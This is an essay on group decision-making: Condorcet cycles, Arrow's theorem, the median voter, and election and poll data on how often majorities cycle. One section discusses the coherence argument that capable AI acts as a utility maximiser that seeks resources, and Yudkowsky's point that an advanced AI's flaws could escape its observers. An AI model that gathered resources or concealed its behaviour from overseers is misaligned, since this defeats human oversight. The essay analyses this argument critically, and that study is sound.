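# Can committees, legislatures and boards decide consistently? Aggregation paradoxes and coherence tests for groups

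## What it means for a group to decide consistently

A committee of three has a bequest to spend on a town library, and its current plan is to build a reading room. In March it votes, two to one, to repair the roof instead. In April it votes, two to one, to digitise the archive instead of repairing the roof. In May it votes, two to one, to build a reading room instead of digitising the archive. The committee is back where it began, even though each member ranked the three projects in a fixed order and voted by that order every time. This happened because a different pair of members formed the majority at each meeting.

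Committees, legislatures and boards turn several people's views into one decision, and that decision can fail standards that every member meets. Social choice theory, a field that economists, political scientists and philosophers share, studies how this happens. It takes many of its standards from rational choice theory, which describes how a single decision-maker's choices have to fit together. A coherence test checks whether someone's choices, judgments or plans fit together in that way.

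### The basic terms

For testing purposes, a chooser prefers one option to another if they are disposed to choose it when those two are on offer. A diner who takes the soup whenever the choice is soup or salad prefers soup to salad. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) defines preference this way in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because he wants to predict behaviour, and the definition lets him leave open what, if anything, goes on in the chooser's mind.

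Under majority rule, each member votes for one of two options, and the option with more votes wins. For example, a board of five might pick Leeds over York for its new office by three votes to two.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If you would take soup over salad and salad over bread, you should take soup over bread.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can compare two jobs by salary but has no view on whether a job beats a year of travel has incomplete preferences.

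Expected utility extends all this to choices with uncertain results. Bales starts from a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility uses the same arithmetic but replaces pounds with utilities, numbers that measure how much the chooser wants each outcome, and replaces known odds with the chooser's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over every possible state of the world *s*, of Cr(*s*) × U(*a* in *s*), where Cr is the degree of belief in the state and U is the utility of what the act leads to there.

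Mathematicians have proved that a chooser whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity behaves as if maximising this sum. Independence says that if you prefer A to B, you still do when someone mixes the same chance of a third thing into both. Continuity says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and would keep B when C is likely enough. "As if" means that the chooser doesn't have to calculate the sum or have any numbers in mind.

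We can say that a group prefers A to B if its own decision rule, applied to its members as they are, would select A over B. The vote need not take place, and the group need not have a mind, so this leaves open whether a group can be an agent in its own right. The definition makes a group's preference depend on its rule as well as its members. Suppose the board of five needs four votes to move. If three members favour Leeds and two favour York, the board stays in whichever of the two cities it is already in.

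A small cut in the Leeds rent would test whether the board is indifferent between Leeds and York. An indifferent board would then choose Leeds, because any small advantage breaks a tie. But the two members who want York may still want it, leaving the board unable to decide. In that case, the board neither ranks one option above the other nor treats them as equal, so completeness fails.

### What a coherence test can check

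Rankings are the most familiar thing to test for consistency. The library committee's ranking fails the test of transitivity because it places the roof above the reading room, the archive above the roof, and the reading room above the archive. We cannot assign the three projects numbers that match this ranking.

A group can also be inconsistent in how much it spends to get the same result. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, then the same money could have saved more people if spent differently (leaving aside projects too large for the budget). A board with the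 same goal could fail this test if it had one subcommittee for transplants and another for equipment. If the first approved the liver transplant and the second turned down the dialysis machine, the board would let three patients die to save one and spend an extra $900,000, even though everyone on both subcommittees wanted to save as many people as possible.

A test of judgments applies to what a body holds to be true. A company's board might find that a safety rule applies to its product, that the rule demands a recall of any product to which it applies, and that no recall is necessary. These three findings are inconsistent, although any two of them could be true together. Degrees of belief can also be inconsistent. Yudkowsky considers someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. He offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in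 return for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

Plans are harder to test, because they spread choices over time or make them depend on events. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a version of the Allais paradox, a famous experiment on gambles. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. In a separate group, most subjects prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front of it, where heads means you get nothing. The two preferences contradict each other, though each sounds sensible alone. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m).

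The contradiction appears when someone with both preferences makes a plan. Before the toss, they decide to go for the $5 million if the coin comes up tails. When it does, they switch to the safe million, though they have learned nothing they hadn't already planned for. A city council does the same when it resolves to sign a risky contract if state funding comes through, then backs out because the funding has come through.

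### The argument from coherence to goals

Why should anyone outside the theory mind if a group fails such a test? Much of the recent interest in coherence comes from an argument about advanced AI, which Bales traces to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky. In outline:

1. Capable systems avoid self-defeating choices.
2. Whatever avoids self-defeating choices behaves as if it maximised a utility function.
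3. Such a maximiser has goals, and seeks the means to them.

A choice is self-defeating in this sense if it leaves the chooser worse off, by the chooser's own standards, than another available choice. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells Omohundro's example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis. The case Bales gives for the opening premise is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and a system that anyone can lead into a guaranteed loss is to that extent incompetent, so their work will tend to remove the flaw.

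The middle premise rests on the mathematics of the four conditions and on arguments that anyone who violates one is open to loss. The hoped-for result, as Arbital describes it, is that if no consistent ranking fits a system's behaviour, the system must be passing up a strategy that would have served it better. Philosophers dispute whether anyone has established this for all four conditions.

The usual source for the last premise is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. He holds that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise the worry that such systems would by default have reason to gather computing power and other resources,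 whatever their final goals. They call the existing arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to state them mathematically.

Legislatures and large firms are capable by any ordinary measure. Legislatures raise taxes and fight wars, and large firms build things that no individual could. If these groups also choose in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then capability does not guarantee coherence.

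Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful AI may fall short of it. But if the AI is far cleverer than its observers, he argues, they won't be able to spot the failures, and it will look coherent to them. This protects the premise for machines but not for committees, because anyone who reads a committee's minutes can see the cycle in its decisions.

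The premise could still survive in a weaker form. Perhaps real groups' choices seldom cycle, because their procedures prevent it. Or perhaps they do cycle, and the groups would achieve more if they stopped. Both are empirical claims that the definitions can't settle. There is also less reason to expect inconsistency to be corrected in groups than in AI. Developers can test and retrain a machine, whereas a legislature mostly answers to voters, who may not notice an inconsistency or care about it. Firms face competitors, who probably put them under more pressure to correct it.

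AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A committee has preferences in the thin sense defined above, and I think that is enough for the waste to be real, even if one objects that they are not the committee's own.

If the library committee pays an architect each time it changes its plan, less of the bequest is left for whichever project it ends up with, and all three members would regret that.

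### Shah's objection, and the reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system can maximise a utility function without having goals. Any system, however it behaves, maximises some utility function over whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that happens and everything the system does. One such function assigns 1 whenever the system does what it would in fact do at that point in the history, and 0 whenever it does anything else. Even a robot that only twitches at random maximises a function like this, but nobody would credit the robot with goals or expect it to gather resources.

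The library committee can also be counted as consistent. If the sequence from reading room to roof to archive and back scores 1, and every other sequence scores 0, then the committee's spring was a complete success. Valuing a sequence for more than its end point can be reasonable. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a round trip to Paris. The airline could claim to have taken the traveller's money for nothing, since the traveller ends up at home again, but the traveller doesn't mind because they wanted the trip.

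So saying that something maximises *some* utility function rules out no behaviour and doesn't show whether the thing has goals. Even a critical reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

A coherence test is informative only if the tester fixes the options before looking at the votes, because a tester who can redefine them afterwards can make any voting record count as consistent. If the tester specifies in advance that the outcomes are the roof, the archive and the reading room, and that a reading room in May is the same outcome as a reading room in February, then no utility function fits the committee's votes and the committee fails the test.

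The assumption that the options are fixed can be wrong, though. If three towns take turns hosting an annual fair, their council's choices would appear to move in a circle if the options were just the towns. But the council wants a fair rotation, so a sensible test would include "the town that has waited longest" as an option. Many groups care about turn-taking, precedent and due process, all of which depend on what happened before. A tester who leaves out that history will mistake a procedure people value for inconsistency.

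Groups are easier to test than a robot in one respect. An observer of the robot sees a single history and has to guess what it would have done otherwise. A committee's rule is written down, so anyone who knows the members' rankings can work out what the committee would choose from every pair of options at a single point in time. Showing that the committee is inconsistent then doesn't depend on a sequence of votes over several months, which would leave more room for reinterpretation. Someone defending the committee could still claim that the roof chosen over the reading room is a different thing from the roof chosen over the archive, but for most motions that a committee debates, such a claim would be implausible.

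The reply defends the tests, but it gives less support to the last premise of the argument. A consistent ranking of listed options gives us only a utility function over those options. To conclude that a group will seek power or money, we must also assume that it cares about how the world turns out and that more resources would help it bring about what it wants. Omohundro's argument takes the first assumption for granted, since it begins with systems that already seek goals. AI Impacts claims in its title only that coherence arguments supply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is much weaker than a proof. The missing assumptions are easy to supply for many groups, since a company's shareholders want profits and an army's commanders want victories, but the library committee could rank its three projects consistently without wanting to raise more money.

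## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The library committee's votes follow a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in 1785. Call the reading room A, the archive B and the roof C. The members rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | B | C |
| Member 2 | B | C | A |
| Member 3 | C | A | B |

Now let the committee vote on two options at a time.

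| Vote | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Members 1 and 3 | Member 2 | A wins, 2–1 |
| B against C | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 | B wins, 2–1 |
| C against A | Members 2 and 3 | Member 1 | C wins, 2–1 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a majority cycle. There is no Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote). Whatever the committee chooses, there is another option that two of its three members prefer.

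Larger groups can cycle in the same way. In *Cycles and Social Choice*, the political scientist Thomas Schwartz divides the voters into three factions, each with fewer than half the votes, and gives each faction one of Condorcet's three rankings. Any two factions then outvote the third. This works for any group of three or more voters except a group of four, which has to split two, one and one, so the two single voters can only tie with the pair.

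In 1953 David McGarvey proved the more general result that any pattern of wins and losses between pairs of options can be produced by majority vote among some group of voters with consistent rankings. To make X beat Y, his method adds two voters. One ranks X first, Y second and the other options below them in some order. The other ranks those other options first, in the reverse order, and puts X and then Y at the bottom. Both voters prefer X to Y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. The method repeats this for each pair in the pattern. Four options make six pairs, so twelve voters are enough, and every vote comes out seven to five.

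Even if every member's preferences are consistent, the majority's preferences between pairs of options can form any pattern. McGarvey proved this by constructing voters' rankings to produce each pattern, so his result doesn't show how often real voters have such rankings.

### Arrow's conditions

*Public Choice* (2024) reports that when the economist Duncan Black began working on the logic of committee votes in the 1940s, he was surprised to find that only Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll, had worked out any of it before him. These writers studied how particular voting procedures behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Kenneth Arrow instead listed what a reasonable aggregation rule (a procedure that turns the members' preferences into the group's) ought to do, and asked which rules do it. He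 did this work as a graduate student and published it in 1951.

Arrow allowed the rule to use the members' rankings and nothing else. He thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. In their modern form, his conditions are these:

- All rankings admitted: the rule has to give a result whatever the members' rankings are. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so a committee of three can present the rule with 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
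- Unanimity respected: if every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends on how the members rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.
- A transitive and complete group ranking: the rule puts the options in order from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
- No dictator: there is no member whose every preference becomes the group's preference regardless of what the others want.

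Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting meets four of Arrow's conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails independence. With three options, each member gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In an example of Schwartz's, three members rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B wins with seven points to A's six. Now suppose the last two members rank B, A, C instead. No member has changed their order of A and B, yet A now wins by eight points to seven.

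Gerry Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, blames the independence condition rather than the Borda count. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to work out whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and so was relevant in the ordinary sense. Iain McLean defends the condition because without it voters can manipulate the result. In the Borda example, if the last two members' honest ranking is B, A, C, they can make B win instead of lose by ranking C above A. Both points seem right, which makes independence the easiest of the five conditions to give up, though giving it up has a serious drawback.

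### How the proof works

Arrow's book introduced the idea of a decisive coalition, which *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) analyses in detail. A coalition is decisive on A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The proof of Arrow's theorem shows that a coalition decisive on one pair of options is decisive on every pair, and then that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller one, so a single person must be decisive.

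Suppose some coalition can get A ranked above B even when everyone outside it prefers B. Let its members rank A, then B, then C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. By assumption, the group prefers A to B. Everyone prefers B to C, so by unanimity the group does too. Transitivity then puts A above C, although we haven't specified how the outsiders rank A against C. By independence, the group's ranking of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two options, so the coalition gets A above C whatever the outsiders think. Repeating the argument with the options rearranged covers every other pair, so a coalition that can win on one pair against everyone else's opposition is decisive on all pairs.

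Suppose a decisive coalition with at least two members is split into two parts, East and West. East ranks the options A, B, C, West ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the coalition ranks them C, A, B. These are Condorcet's three rankings again. Everyone in the coalition prefers B to C, so the group does too. The group's ranking is complete, so it must also compare A with B. If it ranks A level with B or higher, transitivity puts A above C, which only East prefers. If it ranks B above A, it agrees with West against everyone else. In either case, one part of the coalition has won a pair against everyone else and is therefore decisive on all pairs.

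By the unanimity condition, the whole membership is a decisive coalition. When a decisive coalition of two or more members is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive. In a finite group, repeatedly splitting the decisive part eventually leaves a dictator, a single member who is decisive on everything.

Majority rule avoids this outcome by violating transitivity. In the library committee, members 1 and 2 form a decisive coalition, with member 1 as East and member 2 as West. The majority ranks A above B and B above C. Transitivity would then require the committee to rank A above C, siding with member 1 against both colleagues, but the majority ranks C above A.

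Schwartz points out that Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that every democratic procedure must produce cycles, because the theorem demands a transitive ranking, which is a much stronger requirement than a ranking without cycles. For example, a committee never cycles if it prefers one option to another only when every member does and treats all other pairs as tied. But its ranking may not be transitive. Suppose it has two members, one of whom ranks the options C, A, B and the other B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet both members prefer C to A. Transitivity rules this out, because two options that tie with B must tie with each other. Schwartz shows that only slightly stronger assumptions are needed to guarantee cycles.

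### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but a real committee may never encounter most of them. Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles disappear if the members' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a single line, the same for every member, so that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

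Suppose five councillors are setting a library's annual budget, and their favourite figures are £20,000, £30,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £90,000. A budget of £50,000 beats any lower figure because the three councillors who want £50,000 or more will vote for it, and it beats any higher figure because the three who want £50,000 or less will vote for it. So the favourite of the median voter, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, is a Condorcet winner. Black also proved that with an odd number of voters the majority's entire ranking is transitive. With an even number, ties can make it intransitive. One solution is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, much as a committee might give its chair a casting vote and publish in advance how the chair will use it.

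The median voter theorem applies even though the councillors disagree about how much to spend, as long as they all see the choice as one of more or less spending. Condorcet's three rankings can't fit on a line in this way, because each option is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences the middle of three options is nobody's last choice.

Even a simple choice about how much to spend can produce a majority cycle. Suppose the options for a roof are to do nothing, patch it for £50,000 or replace it for £100,000. Member 1 wants to spend as little as possible. Member 2 prefers the patch, then the replacement, then nothing. Member 3 thinks a patch would be a waste of money, and wants a replacement or, failing that, nothing. These are Condorcet's rankings with new labels. Discussion might help if it persuades member 3 that a patch is better than doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia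 of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this single-peaked shape.

A second dimension causes a bigger problem. Suppose the committee has to decide how much to spend on the roof and how much on the archive, and each member wants the plan closest to their own ideal. In thousands of pounds, with the roof first, member 1's ideal is (20, 20), member 2's is (60, 20) and member 3's is (20, 60). Every member's preferences about each kind of spending are single-peaked. The table gives the straight-line distance from each member's ideal to three possible plans, so smaller is better.

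| | Plan P: (20, 20) | Plan Q: (30, 30) | Plan R: (30, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Member 2 | 40 | 31.6 | 30 |
| Member 3 | 40 | 31.6 | 41.2 |

Members 2 and 3 prefer Q to P because Q gives each of them more of what they care about, even though P looks like the natural compromise, with the median figure for the roof and the median figure for the archive. Members 1 and 2 prefer R to Q, and members 1 and 3 prefer P to R, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

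In one dimension, members who want to move away from the median must favor going either up or down, and neither group is a majority. In two dimensions, members who want quite different things can still favor moving in the same direction. The economist Charles Plott showed that, broadly, a plan at one member's ideal point is safe from replacement if the other members' ideal points pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. A small change in one member's opinion can upset that balance, which is why Schwartz describes instability in two or more dimensions as nearly certain. He also warns that people have read too much into such results. Some majority would vote to replace an unstable plan, but nobody may propose the replacement, or the rules may not allow a vote on it.

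### Whether a group can be irrational at all

Arrow originally required a transitive ranking because he thought a group's choices should reflect rational choice. The economist James Buchanan replied in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) that this applies a property of individual choice to something of a different kind. He and Gordon Tullock later explained the objection in a 1962 chapter, *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, which Econlib reprints. They argue that unless we think of a group as a sort of organism, it is hard to see why its decisions should aim at any goal. Individuals choose, and an agreed rule combines their choices to produce a result. Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to expect the results to form an orderly pattern, or to consider such a pattern desirable. They accept that one could judge a group by goals its members widely share, but think this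 helps little when people want different things from politics.

Part of this objection is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* describe "preference" in social choice theory as to some extent a term of art, which doesn't presuppose that groups have minds. The library committee's votes form a cycle whether or not a committee can be rational. Buchanan's real challenge is to explain why anyone should regard the cycle as a defect.

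Arrow gave a new answer in the second edition of his book, in 1963. He argued that a transitive ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path it takes to get there. In Condorcet's example, the majority ranking isn't transitive, and the choice depends on the order of the votes. If the committee votes on A against B first and then puts the winner up against C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B against C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with C against A, it ends up with B. Whoever sets the order may therefore be able to choose the result. Arrow's answer doesn't depend on a group mind, because a member who loses only because the clerk listed the motions alphabetically has a good complaint as an individual.

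Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made Arrow's idea exact. A group can divide its options into smaller sets, choose the best from each, and then choose from those. Its procedure is path independent if the final choice is the same however it divides the options. Condorcet's committee fails this test. If it divides the options into {A, B} and {B, C}, it picks A and B, and then A, but if it divides them into {A, C} and {B, C}, it picks C and B, and then B.

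But Plott found that passing the test takes less than Arrow had demanded, because strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. For example, the two-member committee that acts only on unanimous preferences rejects A, because both members prefer C, and keeps B and C, which nothing beats. It reaches the same shortlist however it divides the options. Yet no utility function fits its preferences, since A and B would need equal numbers, as would B and C, but C would need a higher number than A. A group can therefore answer Arrow's worry about the order of votes without behaving as if it maximised a utility function.

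So Arrow's reply to Buchanan justifies objecting to cycles, but not the full condition in his theorem. Relaxing the condition this far helps less than one might hope. The committee in the example still has to choose between B and C. Allan Gibbard also proved that if ties need not be transitive but Arrow's other conditions still hold, every remaining rule gives power to a fixed set of members. The group adopts any preference that all of them share, and any one of them can veto a preference that he or she opposes.

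## How often majorities cycle in practice

To find out how often majorities cycle, we need either an assumption about how people rank options or a record of how they have ranked them.

The simplest assumption is that every ranking is equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle arises only if each voter holds a different one of Condorcet's three rankings, or a different one of the same three rankings reversed. The voters can hold each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations cycle, or 5.6%. The rate rises with the number of voters towards a limit. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) gives that limit as 8.77%.

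The chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a paper on training language models. With three voters, the chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of options, so going from 100 options to 400 about halves it.

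These probabilities are not forecasts, because they depend on how voters' rankings are distributed. If all rankings are equally likely, every head-to-head vote is a coin toss, and luck decides the result even among millions of voters. Any shared leaning changes that. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model in which voters' rankings cluster around a common reference ranking. However weakly they cluster, the candidate at the top of the reference ranking is almost certain to be a Condorcet winner if the electorate is large enough. Song describes a similar result for voters whose ideal points cluster around a centre and who prefer the nearest candidate. So a large electorate choosing among three candidates should cycle almost 9% of the time if opinion is perfectly balanced, and almost never if it leans in one of these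 ways.

A small group with a very long list of options, however, is unlikely to have a Condorcet winner if all rankings are equally likely. Liu and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic, but they prove that a Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely when some options are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

### What surveys of voters show

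For a long time the evidence came from scattered studies. William Gehrlein surveyed them in *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006) and concluded that cycles had clearly occurred in some real elections but didn't seem widespread. Adrian van Deemen's 2014 survey covered 47 studies and 265 elections, according to Song, and van Deemen still considered the question unsettled. Most of those studies looked at only a few elections. That makes it hard to estimate how often cycles occur, since a researcher who writes up a single election may well have picked it because the result looked odd.

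Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analyzed surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents had scored parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the scores into rankings, treating equal scores as indifference, and calculated the result of every head-to-head vote among the roughly 1,730 respondents per election.

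The study found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and a cycle in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011.

A narrow majority in a survey may not exist in the country as a whole, so Barbaro and Kurella also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the samples contained a cycle. For the Peruvian presidential election, about three-quarters of the samples gave a consistent ranking. When they reweighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters the survey had missed, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo beat every rival in 96.7% of them.

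Reweighting doesn't always help, though. It produced cycles in 11.4% of the samples for Croatia's 2007 election, and weights exist for only some of the surveys. It is safer to say that cycles are very rare in these elections than that there were none.

A group can also have a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the losing options. Barbaro and Kurella checked for this by taking the parties or candidates three at a time, and found five cycles among 8,099 triples. Song did the same with German surveys that asked people to score leading politicians, and found 206 cycles, including partial ones, among 181,579 triples, or about one in 881. If all rankings were equally likely, we would expect nearly 16,000.

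A group can fail a coherence test without cycling. Vicente Fox won the most votes in Mexico's 2000 presidential election even though survey evidence indicates that he would have lost to each of his rivals in a two-way race. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, who would have beaten each of the others (making him the Condorcet winner), came third. The electorate chose Fox from the full list but would have chosen his opponent in every pair, so no utility function over the candidates fits its choices. Milder versions of this seem fairly common. Barbaro and Kurella estimate that the Condorcet winner got the most votes in only 79% of presidential elections, so in about a fifth of them the leading candidate would have lost to at least one rival in a two-way race. The fault lies with a voting rule that counts only first choices, which a group can replace.

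### Ranked ballots and online polls

Survey scores are a substitute for real rankings, which some elections collect on the ballot itself. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) collected data from nearly 2,000 such elections to test a new method of counting votes. They also used 22,309 polls from a free website where any group can set up a ranked vote.

| | Contests | Contests without a Condorcet winner | Average number of voters |
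|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 | 5,125 |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 33 (in polls with a winner) |

Both American cases are real cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon to Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah to Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, voters preferred Mike Hutchinson to Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. In each race, a few dozen voters could have broken the cycle by ranking the candidates differently.

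The other rows are harder to interpret because a tie can also leave a contest without a Condorcet winner. If two candidates beat everyone else and tie with each other, neither beats every rival, but the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. Two of the fourteen Scottish contests may be like this, since one of the standard methods that Todd and Volić tried on them ended in a tie. The distinction between ties and cycles also explains a result that seems to contradict Barbaro and Kurella's. They report that Desai and Kalandrakis, studying 196 parliamentary elections, seldom found a party that beat all the others but always found at least one that no other party beat.

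Ties matter most in small groups. If ten people each choose between two options by tossing a coin, they split five to five about a quarter of the time. With 300 people, they split evenly less than 5% of the time.

That makes the online polls hard to interpret. More than a quarter of these contests lack a Condorcet winner, and Todd and Volić don't say how many of those are ties. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the polling site, for its non-political polls. Of those with at least ten votes, 83% had a Condorcet winner, and of those with at least 300 votes, 98.8% did. So at most 17% of the first group had a cycle for first place, and ties could make the true figure much lower. But these polls are the closest in the data to committee votes, with a few dozen voters and an average of nine options, and they don't rule out cycles being much more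 common in small groups than in national elections.

The large polls are also evidence against the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, about 9% of large polls with three options would have no winner, and the share would be higher with more options. Myers found that only 1.2% of the large polls had no winner.

### Why elections so rarely cycle

Single-peaked preferences would prevent cycles, but no large electorate has them, because among thousands of voters somebody will hold almost any ranking. Barbaro and Kurella find, however, that the rankings needed for a cycle are rare.

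Their closest case is the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 narrowly beat GroenLinks. A slightly different sample was still less likely to produce a cycle than these thin margins suggest. GroenLinks would have to overtake the VVD, and the VVD overtake D66, while D66 stayed ahead of GroenLinks. The only voters who help with both changes are those who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Adding sixteen of them would produce a cycle, but only 50 of the 938 respondents held this ranking, which means liking the left best and still preferring the conservatives to the centre. Most other voters who help with one change hinder the other or make no difference to it.

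Some candidates are also more popular overall than others. Song compared pairs of German politicians by their median score. Where the medians differed, the politician with the lower one won the head-to-head vote in only 213 of 41,512 pairs. A ranking by median can't contain a cycle, so majorities that nearly always follow the medians will hardly ever cycle. This may be why cycles are also rare for films, which nobody ranks from left to right. Song reports that Nicholas Mattei built three-way contests from Netflix users' star ratings and found cycles in about one in 2,000 of them.

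Barbaro and Kurella's results suggest that a single political dimension doesn't fully explain why elections avoid cycles. A party's distance from a voter on the left–right scale did predict the voter's score for it, but they needed three separate dimensions to account for the scores in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. Plott's conditions for a stable winner in two dimensions almost never hold, so it remains to be explained why these electorates have winners.

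Part of the answer is probably that voters in an election choose from a short, fixed list. In the earlier example of roof and archive spending, plan P lost only because someone could draw up plan Q to beat it. An election with six parties offers only six of the many possible sets of policies, and nobody can add a seventh on polling day to defeat the leader.

### Riker's cases and votes on policy

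Legislatures do draw up new proposals, and many of the best-known claims about cycles concern them. The American political scientist William Riker looked for cycles throughout political history. One of his best-known examples comes from 1956, when the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help fund school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then rejected the amended bill.

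Riker argued that the original bill would have passed without Powell's amendment. If so, the House preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended bill, and the original bill to no bill, which is a cycle. But the House voted on only the first two of these comparisons. If the original bill would also have failed, the House preferred no bill to either version, and there was no cycle.

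The vote on the amendment is also uncertain evidence. A member who opposed all federal spending on schools had a reason to support the Powell amendment, because it made the bill easier to defeat. If enough members voted strategically, that is, with a view to the final outcome, the vote doesn't show which version of the bill most of them preferred.

Gerry Mackie and other critics of Riker's evidence object that many of the alleged cycles are anecdotal or depend on guesses about what people preferred, according to *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2016). Kurrild-Klitgaard is sympathetic to Riker, but accepts that most of Riker's historical examples rested on hypotheses of this kind. He offers what he considers a stronger case. In a poll of 355 Republican voters in spring 2015, Scott Walker led Jeb Bush by 46% to 42%, Bush led Ted Cruz by 49% to 40%, and Cruz led Walker by 41%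 to 36%. The poll recorded voters' preferences, but the sample is small and none of the three leads is statistically significant. Kurrild-Klitgaard acknowledges this and claims only that there appears to have been a cycle.

The evidence from elections favors Mackie's view that cycles are rare. Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections in earlier research that probably had a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American one of 2016, and no robust case of their own.

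There is less evidence on policy decisions, and it is less favourable to Mackie. John Blydenburgh reported cycles in the US House in 1932 and 1938. Noël Vergunst identified a likely one in the Dutch lower house in 1995, in a decision about the Borssele nuclear power station, and Marcel van Dam reported another there the following year. Daniel Bochsler found one in a 2004 referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern.

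The Dutch case lets us compare a parliament with the voters who elected it. Van Deemen and Vergunst (1998), in *Empirical Evidence of Paradoxes of Voting in Dutch Elections*, examined four national elections, the last in 1994. Barbaro and Kurella note that they found D66 beating every other party head-to-head that year. The electorate therefore had a Condorcet winner among the parties, but a year later the parliament it had elected probably had none among the options for a power station.

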